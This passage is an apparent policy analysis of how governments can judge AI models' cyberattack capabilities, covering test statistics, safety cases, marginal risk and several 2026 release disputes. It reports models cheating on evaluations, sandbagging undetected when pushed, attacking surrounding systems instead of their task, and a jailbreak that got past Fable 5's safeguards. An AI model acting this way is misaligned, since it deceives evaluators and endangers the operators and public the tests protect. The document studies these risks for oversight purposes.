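If a model completes an attack without cheating, it can do so under those conditions. But if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor tools, too small a budget or too few attempts.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can take over a certain kind of network. If the model has the ability, the test has a 60% chance of revealing it. If the model lacks the ability, there is a 5% chance that it appears to pass, for instance by cheating. The chance that the model has the ability is then:

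after a pass: 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

after a failure: 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30%

A model that passes the test by showing the dangerous ability is almost certainly dangerous, but a model that fails still has a 30% chance of being dangerous. If better elicitation raised the test's chance of revealing the ability from 60% to 95%, a model that failed would have only a 5% chance of being dangerous. Spending on elicitation is therefore especially valuable when a government hopes to clear a model.

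Giving the model more attempts also helps, but ten attempts can still miss a dangerous capability. A model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), and a 26% success rate could easily be enough for an attacker.

Developers can still argue convincingly that a model lacks a dangerous ability. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about cyberattacks in November 2024. The best evidence is that the model fails at a task much easier than the dangerous act, even after testers have trained it on examples and raised its budget until its score stopped improving. For an attack on a power grid, that might mean repeatedly failing to cross from the office network to the control network, even with written instructions. The gap in difficulty between the failed task and the dangerous act should also be wide enough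 to allow for better tools after release. The argument is much weaker if the model fails only at the last step.

METR made a reasonable argument of this kind about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The estimate fitted the existing trend, and METR knew of no change in the model's design, training incentives or access that would greatly increase the risk. It concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor for two threats: automated AI research and models copying themselves without permission.

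The argument was harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, because cheating had ruined the main measurement. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI, and judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgment may well have been correct, but the government should give it less weight because some of the evidence came from the company whose model was under review. OpenAI also had the right to approve the publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

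By August 2026, OpenAI could no longer make an inability argument about cyberattacks for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the model's early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. A developer in that position has to base its safety argument on its safeguards instead.

### Whether ranges exaggerate the danger

Some security experts think cyber range results make models look more dangerous than they would be against a well-defended organisation. Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026) reports that Schneier, a prominent security technologist, called the publicity around Mythos Preview "very much a PR play by Anthropic". He accepted that AI was already extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws, but thought the results might overstate how close it was to real attacks.

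Practitioners raised related doubts. In *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing*, the security firm TrustedSec called Mythos impressive but argued that people were focusing on its most dramatic abilities and overlooking what mattered to most defenders. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that companies that had used such models found they worked best alongside experienced researchers. One of these companies, XBOW, found Mythos worse at confirming that an exploit worked than at searching source code, and said it sometimes overstated how much a flaw mattered in practice.

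These criticisms date from spring 2026, when the best range result came from The Last Ones. Later results have answered some of them. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the success on Zero Energy, and that result removed the objection that the network was too easy. A government that had dismissed the April result for that reason would have had less than eight months to prepare.

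Neither AISI range had a security team, and the experiments with AI defenders suggest that a team that reacts quickly can stop many attacks. Tests on undefended ranges therefore probably overstate the danger to an organisation that watches its network day and night. They are a much better guide to what would happen at a small water company where nobody checks the alarms over the weekend.

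## Turning test results into a finding

A finding is the assessor's written judgement on whether a model endangers a particular function. Test scores alone aren't enough to reach one. AISI can count how often a model takes over a simulated network, but someone still has to decide how much of that count could be due to chance, who has to prove their case, and which mistake would harm the country less.

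### What a dozen runs can show

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network in 12 of 12 runs. Its true success rate there could still be below 100%, since a model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 28% chance of doing so twelve times in a row. To find out how low the true rate could plausibly be, an assessor looks for the rate at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

rate^12 = 0.05, so rate = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%

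If a model succeeds in all 12 runs, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is above 78%, because at that rate or lower, the chance of 12 straight successes is at most about 5%. Likewise, if the model fails all 12 runs, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. To get that upper limit below 5%, testers need about 59 failures in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

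| Number of runs | If all succeed, the true rate is above | If all fail, the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 12 | 78% | 22% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

Clearing a model takes many more runs than flagging it as a threat, because even a 5% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry. But the extra runs are cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 59 runs would cost about $10,000, or somewhat more if failed runs use up their whole budget.

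A short run of failures proves little. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the Elite challenges, but there were only seven, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If those seven are a fair sample, the model might still be able to break up to 35% of such targets.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the success rate is the same in each. AISI's twelve runs all used the same network, with the same error in the router and the same Windows protections switched off, so the 78% figure applies to Zero Energy as AISI built it. Zero Energy is a sample of one company network, and another hundred runs on it wouldn't change that. UK AISI has published HiBayES, a statistical framework that accounts for this kind of grouping in test results. Failures can also share a cause. If a faulty tool stops the model every time, 59 failures provide little more evidence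 than one failure would.

### Proving danger or ruling it out

Even after many test runs, some doubt remains, and a government has to decide in advance whether that doubt counts for or against the model. It can act only when testers have shown that a model is dangerous, or whenever they can't rule the danger out. OpenAI used the second, stricter rule for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, and the case is documented well enough to show how the rule works.

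OpenAI took precautions with Astra for 25 days before concluding that the model was Critical, the top level for cyber capability in the company's own framework. On 7 August, after a few days of preliminary tests, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at that level. It tightened security and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that by 18 August the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

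Those precautions took substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. The Hugging Face break-in had also prompted some of these measures, including the two-week pause, so it is unclear how many of those resources went to the precautionary rating alone.

The evidence behind the final rating varied in quality. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, whose public version has 41 known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a memorized flaw from the following year. OpenAI then built a version with 20 newer flaws, and Astra found and exploited two more that nobody had known about.

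The better evidence came from tests against real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts set a goal and supervised for safety, but they were not allowed to give Astra ideas. Astra could read the target's source code and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had broken out of a browser's sandbox, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

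The first of OpenAI's two conditions for a Critical rating is that a model can break into "many" hardened critical systems, and one browser and one operating system are thin evidence of that. Irregular saw Astra succeed against phones, browsers and databases, but never against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's testers may have got further because they gave the model more time and help from its copies, or OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". The second condition is that the model can carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The best evidence for this came on 1 December, when AISI published the Zero Energy results. Thesis9 notes that AISI tied its support for the rating to this condition in particular. Someone who demanded proof could reasonably have withheld the Critical rating until those results were published, almost three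 months after customers got the model.

The choice of rule also affects how testers handle a single score. When OpenAI tests for knowledge that could help make biological weapons, it counts refusals as correct answers, because a refusal may hide knowledge. On one test of practical laboratory skills, Astra scored 63%, well under OpenAI's warning line of 80%. Counting refusals as correct raised the score to 90%, above the line.

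For critical functions, a government should act when it can't rule out danger. If it had to prove danger first, a developer would benefit from giving testers little time and a version of the model that refuses to attack. Letting the government act without that proof gives the developer a reason to help testers, because better tests are the quickest way to clear its model.

A government can publish in advance what test results would be enough to clear a model. Otherwise it could hold back any model indefinitely, because nobody can rule out every danger. For a power grid, the standard might be that the model fails in 59 independent attempts to cross from an office network to the control network, after testers have made a serious effort to elicit its full ability.

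### Safety cases

A developer needs more than a low test score to rule out a danger. It can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. A safety case helps a government identify which step of the argument it doubts.

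Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked with AISI on a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to make cyberattacks much more dangerous. The argument goes as follows:

1. Divide cyberattacks into familiar and new kinds.
2. For the familiar kinds, list combinations of attacker, method and target. One example is an amateur with some technical background who uses the model to find flaws in critical national infrastructure.
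3. Choose test tasks that stand in for each danger, and set a pass mark. In the example, the model must not raise the amateur's score to that of someone starting a career in cybersecurity.
4. Run the tests, with the model working alone, helping a person, or both.
5. Show that the testers got the model's full ability and that it was not sandbagging.

New kinds of attack can't be tested in this way, because nobody knows what they will look like. The developer instead has to show that it will watch for them after release, and that it will revise the safety case and withdraw the model quickly if necessary. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail. The harm could happen before anyone notices it, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A hostile state might also train the model on a secret collection of software flaws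 and get more out of it than the testers did.

The template saves work by testing the easiest dangerous tasks, on the assumption that a model that fails them will also fail harder ones. GPT-6 Astra's uneven scores on Irregular's challenges cast doubt on that assumption, so a government should test the model on a few hard tasks even if it fails the easy ones.

Parts of the template are also out of date. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it speculative that an AI would carry out attacks on its own, and thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). By September 2026, OpenAI had found that Astra could sandbag without being detected when testers pushed it to do so. A safety case written now should treat the model itself as a possible attacker and offer evidence that it did not sandbag.

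AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's scores approach the threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter much more. A more capable model needs a different argument, for instance that its safeguards would stop an attacker. In August 2024, AISI still considered capability tests enough to dismiss certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the necessary abilities.

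The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could attach probabilities. The probability that every claim holds would often be well below the probability of any single claim. If a safety case rests on five claims and the assessor is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five hold is 59% (0.9^5), provided the doubts are unrelated.

#### Leaving a safety margin

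A model can improve after its test as people build better tools for it, so a government should set the threshold for clearing a model below the level it considers dangerous. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds for this reason. The following example, with invented numbers, combines this margin with sampling error. Suppose a model becomes dangerous if it can complete a certain attack half the time, and better tools might later add 15 percentage points to its success rate. Testers have it attempt the attack 12 times.

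| Successes in 12 runs | Highest plausible rate today (95% confidence) | With 15 points added | Clear the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 37% | Yes |
| 1 | 34% | 49% | Barely |
| 2 | 44% | 59% | No |

A model that succeeded twice has an observed success rate of 17%, which would look safe if compared directly with 50%. More runs might still clear the model by reducing the sampling error, but they can't reduce the 15-point margin, which depends on how much other people's tools improve. An open-weight model needs a larger margin because outsiders can retrain it and the developer can't withdraw it when they do.

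### What the model adds

A dangerous model may add little risk if attackers already have something as good. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other models, ordinary hacking tools and their own skill. To estimate it, an assessor has to know how good the freely available alternatives are.

The best alternative is usually the leading open-weight model, since no developer can monitor its use or close an account. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From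 these results, AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in each. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its methods to them. It cautioned that they might not repeat the jumps in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

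#### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on 23 July. Moonshot later released the parameters, according to TechInformed.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
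| ExploitBench, flaws used to run the attacker's own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the frontier, but it completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A model that anyone could soon download was therefore able, at least occasionally, to take over a small, weakly defended company once somebody gave it access to the network.

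Ten attempts are too few to estimate Kimi K3's success rate precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%. UK AISI and CAISI also based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than their estimates for other models. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models also depends on the measure. Kimi K3 was only months behind at carrying an attack through a network, but it wrote no complete exploits, while the best American models did so about half the time.

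#### Using marginal risk without being misled by it

A developer can fairly argue that a new model adds little risk if a similar one is already available, but the same argument could justify every release in a long series. Even if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. A government can guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in January 2026.

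If open-weight models will match a closed model's attack skills in four to seven months, making the closed model's skills widely available mainly gives them to criminals that much sooner. Operators of power and payment systems lose the same amount of time to prepare. This loss can still be serious, but it is smaller than the harm from the first open-weight model with the same skills, which ends the preparation time for everybody.

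Marginal risk is not useful for assessing unsanctioned actions. If a grid operator gives an agent access to its control network and the agent causes an outage, it doesn't matter that criminals could have downloaded a similar agent. The operator should compare the agent with the person or software that would otherwise do the job.

### The cost of each mistake

A government can restrict a harmless model, which is a false alarm, or allow a dangerous one, which is a miss. It should restrict the model if the expected cost of a miss is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm. The two are equal when the chance that the model is dangerous is:

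break-even chance = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose, with invented figures, that restricting a harmless model costs $200 million in lost use and delay. Releasing a dangerous closed model costs $800 million, because the developer notices the attacks and withdraws the model within weeks. Releasing the same model with open weights costs $9.8 billion, because nobody can withdraw it. For simplicity, assume a correct decision costs nothing.

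| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected cost of restricting it | Expected cost of a closed release | Expected cost of an open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $198 million | $8 million | $98 million |
| 10% | $180 million | $80 million | $980 million |
| 30% | $140 million | $240 million | $2.94 billion |

The break-even chance of danger is 20% for the closed release and 2% for the open one. If the chance is 10%, the government should therefore allow a closed release and oppose an open one, even though the model and the evidence are the same. If a similar open model is already available and 90% of the harm would happen anyway, the cost of a miss falls to $980 million and the break-even chance for the open release rises to about 17%.

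Better testing can also change the decision. In the earlier invented example, a model that showed no dangerous capability in a weak test still had a 30% chance of being dangerous, while one that showed none in a thorough test had a 5% chance. Given these costs, the thorough test result would justify a closed release but not an open one.

Nobody knows what a national blackout caused by an AI model would cost, so a government can't calculate its threshold this precisely. But the threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, the break-even chance is 20%, and if it is 49 times as bad, the break-even chance is 2%. Officials can debate which ratio is closer to the truth without agreeing on the cost of either error.

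They should also count all the harm a false alarm does, including harm to security. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including network defense, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security tasks. If a restriction delays the repair of a flaw in a water company's software, attackers have longer to exploit the flaw. A developer loses sales from a false alarm, while an attack on the grid mostly harms other people, so the developer will tend to accept a higher chance of danger than the public would. That is a good reason for the government to set the threshold.

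### An example of a finding

The following finding applies the published evidence to a power company. It is an illustration, and no government has issued it.

- **Function:** electricity supply to a city, interrupted for more than two days.
- **Model and conditions:** GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, directed by an attacker who already has a foothold in the power company's office network.
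- **Route:** take over the office network, cross to the control network, change the equipment settings and keep the power off while staff try to restore it.
- **Evidence:** 12 successes in 12 runs on an office network with automated defences but no security team. Several Windows protections were off, and a router error gave the model more access at the start than AISI intended. For industrial controls, the closest evidence is another model, Mythos Preview, which completed a small, undefended range in 3 of 10 attempts.
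- **Confidence:** high that the model can take over an unwatched office network like the one tested, low that it can reach and change the controls, and no basis for judging whether it could prolong the outage.
- **Judgement:** nobody has shown that the model can cause the outage alone, but the government can't rule it out and should treat the model as dangerous to this function.
- **Marginal risk:** substantial now, but open-weight models may have similar skills in four to seven months if the recent gap holds.
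- **What would change the finding:** a completed attack on a defended copy of the whole system would confirm the danger. About 59 independent failures to reach the controls, after thorough elicitation and on several realistic networks, would justify withdrawing the finding.

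## Acting on the finding

Once a government finds that a model endangers a critical function, it can repair the systems the model might attack, control who gets the model, or press for stronger safeguards. The table lists the responses from mildest to most severe, with the US federal authority for each in 2026.

| Response | What it achieves | Main cost | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn operators and repair flaws | Removes weaknesses whichever model an attacker uses | Staff time, and a central list of unrepaired flaws to protect | Executive Order 14409 for coordination; CISA can give orders only to civilian federal agencies |
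| Give defenders early access | Lets them find flaws before attackers do | Everyone else waits | None needed if the developer agrees |
| Release in stages | Limits the damage if safeguards fail | Delayed use and sales | None needed if the developer agrees |
| Require stronger safeguards | Blocks harmful uses while the model stays available | More refusals of legitimate work | No dedicated law |
| Restrict users | Keeps the model from particular groups | Honest members of those groups lose it too | Export-control law, though its reach is disputed |
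| Withdraw the model | Ends access through the developer | Defenders lose the model as well; impossible with open weights | No dedicated law |

### Repairing the systems at risk

Repairing software flaws protects against every attacker, including one with a stolen or foreign model, so a government should start repairs whatever it decides about the model. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House announced it under the name Gold Eagle twelve days after that deadline, on 14 July 2026 (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026).

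Companies can send Gold Eagle the software flaws that AI models have found. It checks that each flaw is real, removes duplicates and passes the rest to the software's maker through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Duplicates are a problem because teams that scan the same software with similar models will often find the same flaws. Gold Eagle also ranks the flaws so that operators know which patches to install first. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that companies should still report an attack in progress through the usual channels.

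Gold Eagle can't force companies to fix flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but a private power company may leave a patch uninstalled for months. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Such help is useful when models find flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

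The clearinghouse also depends on companies being willing to report their own weaknesses. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, cites a lawyer's warning that banks could face regulators or lawsuits if they did so. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* warned that it would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and that it might not cover everything Gold Eagle does. A government that wants candid reports should settle liability before it asks for them. It also has to guard the reports, because a list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to a hostile state. SC Media noted that the administration had not explained at the launch how it would protect sensitive data.

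### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 instead of releasing it to the public, as The Information reported. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the partners could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic made this decision itself, so it needed no legal authority.

The partners' head start was short. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. But on 9 June, nine weeks after presenting Mythos Preview, it launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards. By late July the Chinese company Moonshot was preparing to publish Kimi K3, which had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company. The partners therefore had less than four months before anyone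 could download a model with some of the same ability. That may be enough time to patch a web server, but probably not to replace old controllers in a hundred substations.

Early access also mainly helps the organisations that get it, which tend to be large. To correct this, Section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But a small water company may have nobody who can check a model's findings. In the British trial on government code, people could not keep up with the flaws the models suggested. Small operators will probably benefit more if a government team runs the model for them and sends back a short list of confirmed repairs.

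### Releasing in stages

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 as a preview for around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one that handles science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Quartz (2026) reported that the government wanted to test the security of new models before they became widely available.

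A staged release limits how many people can misuse a model before its developer finds the flaws in its safeguards. Before the preview, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 graphics-processor hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that human testers would continue for two more weeks. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the safeguards interfered with ordinary work. Twenty vetted companies can answer that question fairly well, but they are a poor sample for finding misuse because they are among the customers least likely to attempt it.

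The process delayed access for everyone else. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI also reported that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was below the company's Critical threshold. The administration had lifted the limits by 8 July, less than two weeks after the preview began.

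Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. The company wrote that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, but Quartz reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". A White House official later told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the law, since section 3(c) of the executive order rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence. But two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to stop offering two models, so OpenAI had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

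A government that asks for a staged release should specify what would end each stage, such as a fixed number of days of testing without a serious jailbreak. In June the administration had not yet finished its framework for reviewing models, so OpenAI's customers could not know what conditions would end their wait.

### Strengthening the safeguards

OpenAI found in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. Under its own framework, it delayed the release to strengthen the safeguards, then released the model in stages. It planned to have government agencies test the model, but no law required the delay.

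OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and to refuse a wider range of them from accounts it considers risky. A separate monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised steps. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface ends. On 3 September OpenAI opened the model to organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

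This approach lets most people use a dangerous model for harmless work, but some of that work gets blocked by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could interrupt even tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose that users send a model a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones:

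harmful requests blocked = 0.99 × 100 = 99

harmless requests blocked = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

About 99% of the blocked requests are legitimate, even though the filter is right 99% of the time. If a stricter setting caught the last harmful request but doubled the mistaken blocks, it would block another 10,000 legitimate requests to stop one attack. That could be worthwhile if the attack would black out a city, but not if it would deface a website.

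The release decision also relied on evidence that later proved incomplete. OpenAI had built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. Twenty-five days after the release, AISI published the simulations in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. Those simulations ran without the cyber filters, so they don't prove that customers were in danger. But they suggest that a developer or government should decide before release which later findings would make it review the decision, and who would carry out the review.

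### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most severe response of 2026 began as a restriction on users and became a withdrawal within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, which Anthropic presented as "made safe for general use", has strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

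Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic exported, re-exported or transferred either model. The requirement also covered access by any foreign national except US permanent residents, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer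 that night but kept its other models available.

- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **12 June:** Commerce sends the letter, and Anthropic disables both models.
- **16 June:** Bloomberg publishes the letter.
- **23 June:** a customer with employees in Canada sues to overturn it.
- **26 June:** Commerce exempts certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.
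- **30 June:** Commerce withdraws the requirement for both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide.

Sources differ by a day on when the episode ended, because Commerce acted on 30 June and access returned on 1 July. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) dates the announcement itself to 1 July, although Anthropic made it on 30 June. The reported length varies more, from two weeks in Bove (2026) to roughly three in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) correctly gives 18 days from the first letter to its withdrawal.

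#### The government's reasons

The letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or take the model down. By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", which left export controls as a last resort.

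Anthropic's publicity made this reasoning easier to accept. In April the company had considered Mythos too dangerous for general release. A cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied with the order but disputed it the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, in which a user told the model to fix the flaws in one codebase. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. No tester had discovered a universal jailbreak.

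Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It believed no model could yet resist every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

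#### The tests and the withdrawal

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model the company tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the demonstration gave attackers no new capability.

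Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the technique. The classifier stops it in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account does not include CAISI's scores, so readers cannot tell from it how much the new classifier helped. If CAISI also considered the old safeguards that strong, its opinion supports Anthropic's objection more than it supports the original order.

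Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The order led to a repair and some lasting concessions, but hundreds of millions of people lost a product for more than two weeks over a flaw that Anthropic could fix.

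### Whether the danger was the model or its safeguards

The right remedy depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger is its capability, a better filter can't remove it, because someone who steals the parameters can run the model without the filter. The government then has to concentrate on protecting the parameters, vetting the users who get a less restricted version, and repairing vulnerable systems. If the danger is a gap in the safeguards, the developer can close the gap and testers can check the repair. At most, the public version needs to go offline until the repair has been checked.

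The June dispute was mainly about safeguards. Sacks said the government had offered to let Anthropic fix the jailbreak, and Commerce withdrew its order after Anthropic did. Commerce also restored trusted American partners' access to Mythos 5 four days before it released Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. That sequence makes sense if the concern was that unvetted users could bypass Fable 5's protections.

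The letter's terms did not match that concern. Restricting access by nationality would have left an American criminal able to use the jailbreak while shutting out a British hospital. The letter also covered Mythos 5, even though bypassing Fable 5's safeguards gave nothing new to partners who already had a less restricted model. Commerce probably chose these terms because export law, which restricts access by nationality, was the fastest tool it had.

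A government could settle such a dispute in days by having testers give the same set of difficult hacking tasks to Fable 5 with the jailbreak, to Mythos 5 and to an older public model. If the jailbroken Fable 5 scored close to Mythos 5, the gap in its safeguards would be serious, and suspending the public version would be reasonable. If it scored no better than the older model, the developer could fix the gap while customers kept using Fable 5. Anthropic's tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they don't show what the same technique might have achieved on harder tasks.

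Anthropic has proposed a common scale for such decisions, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

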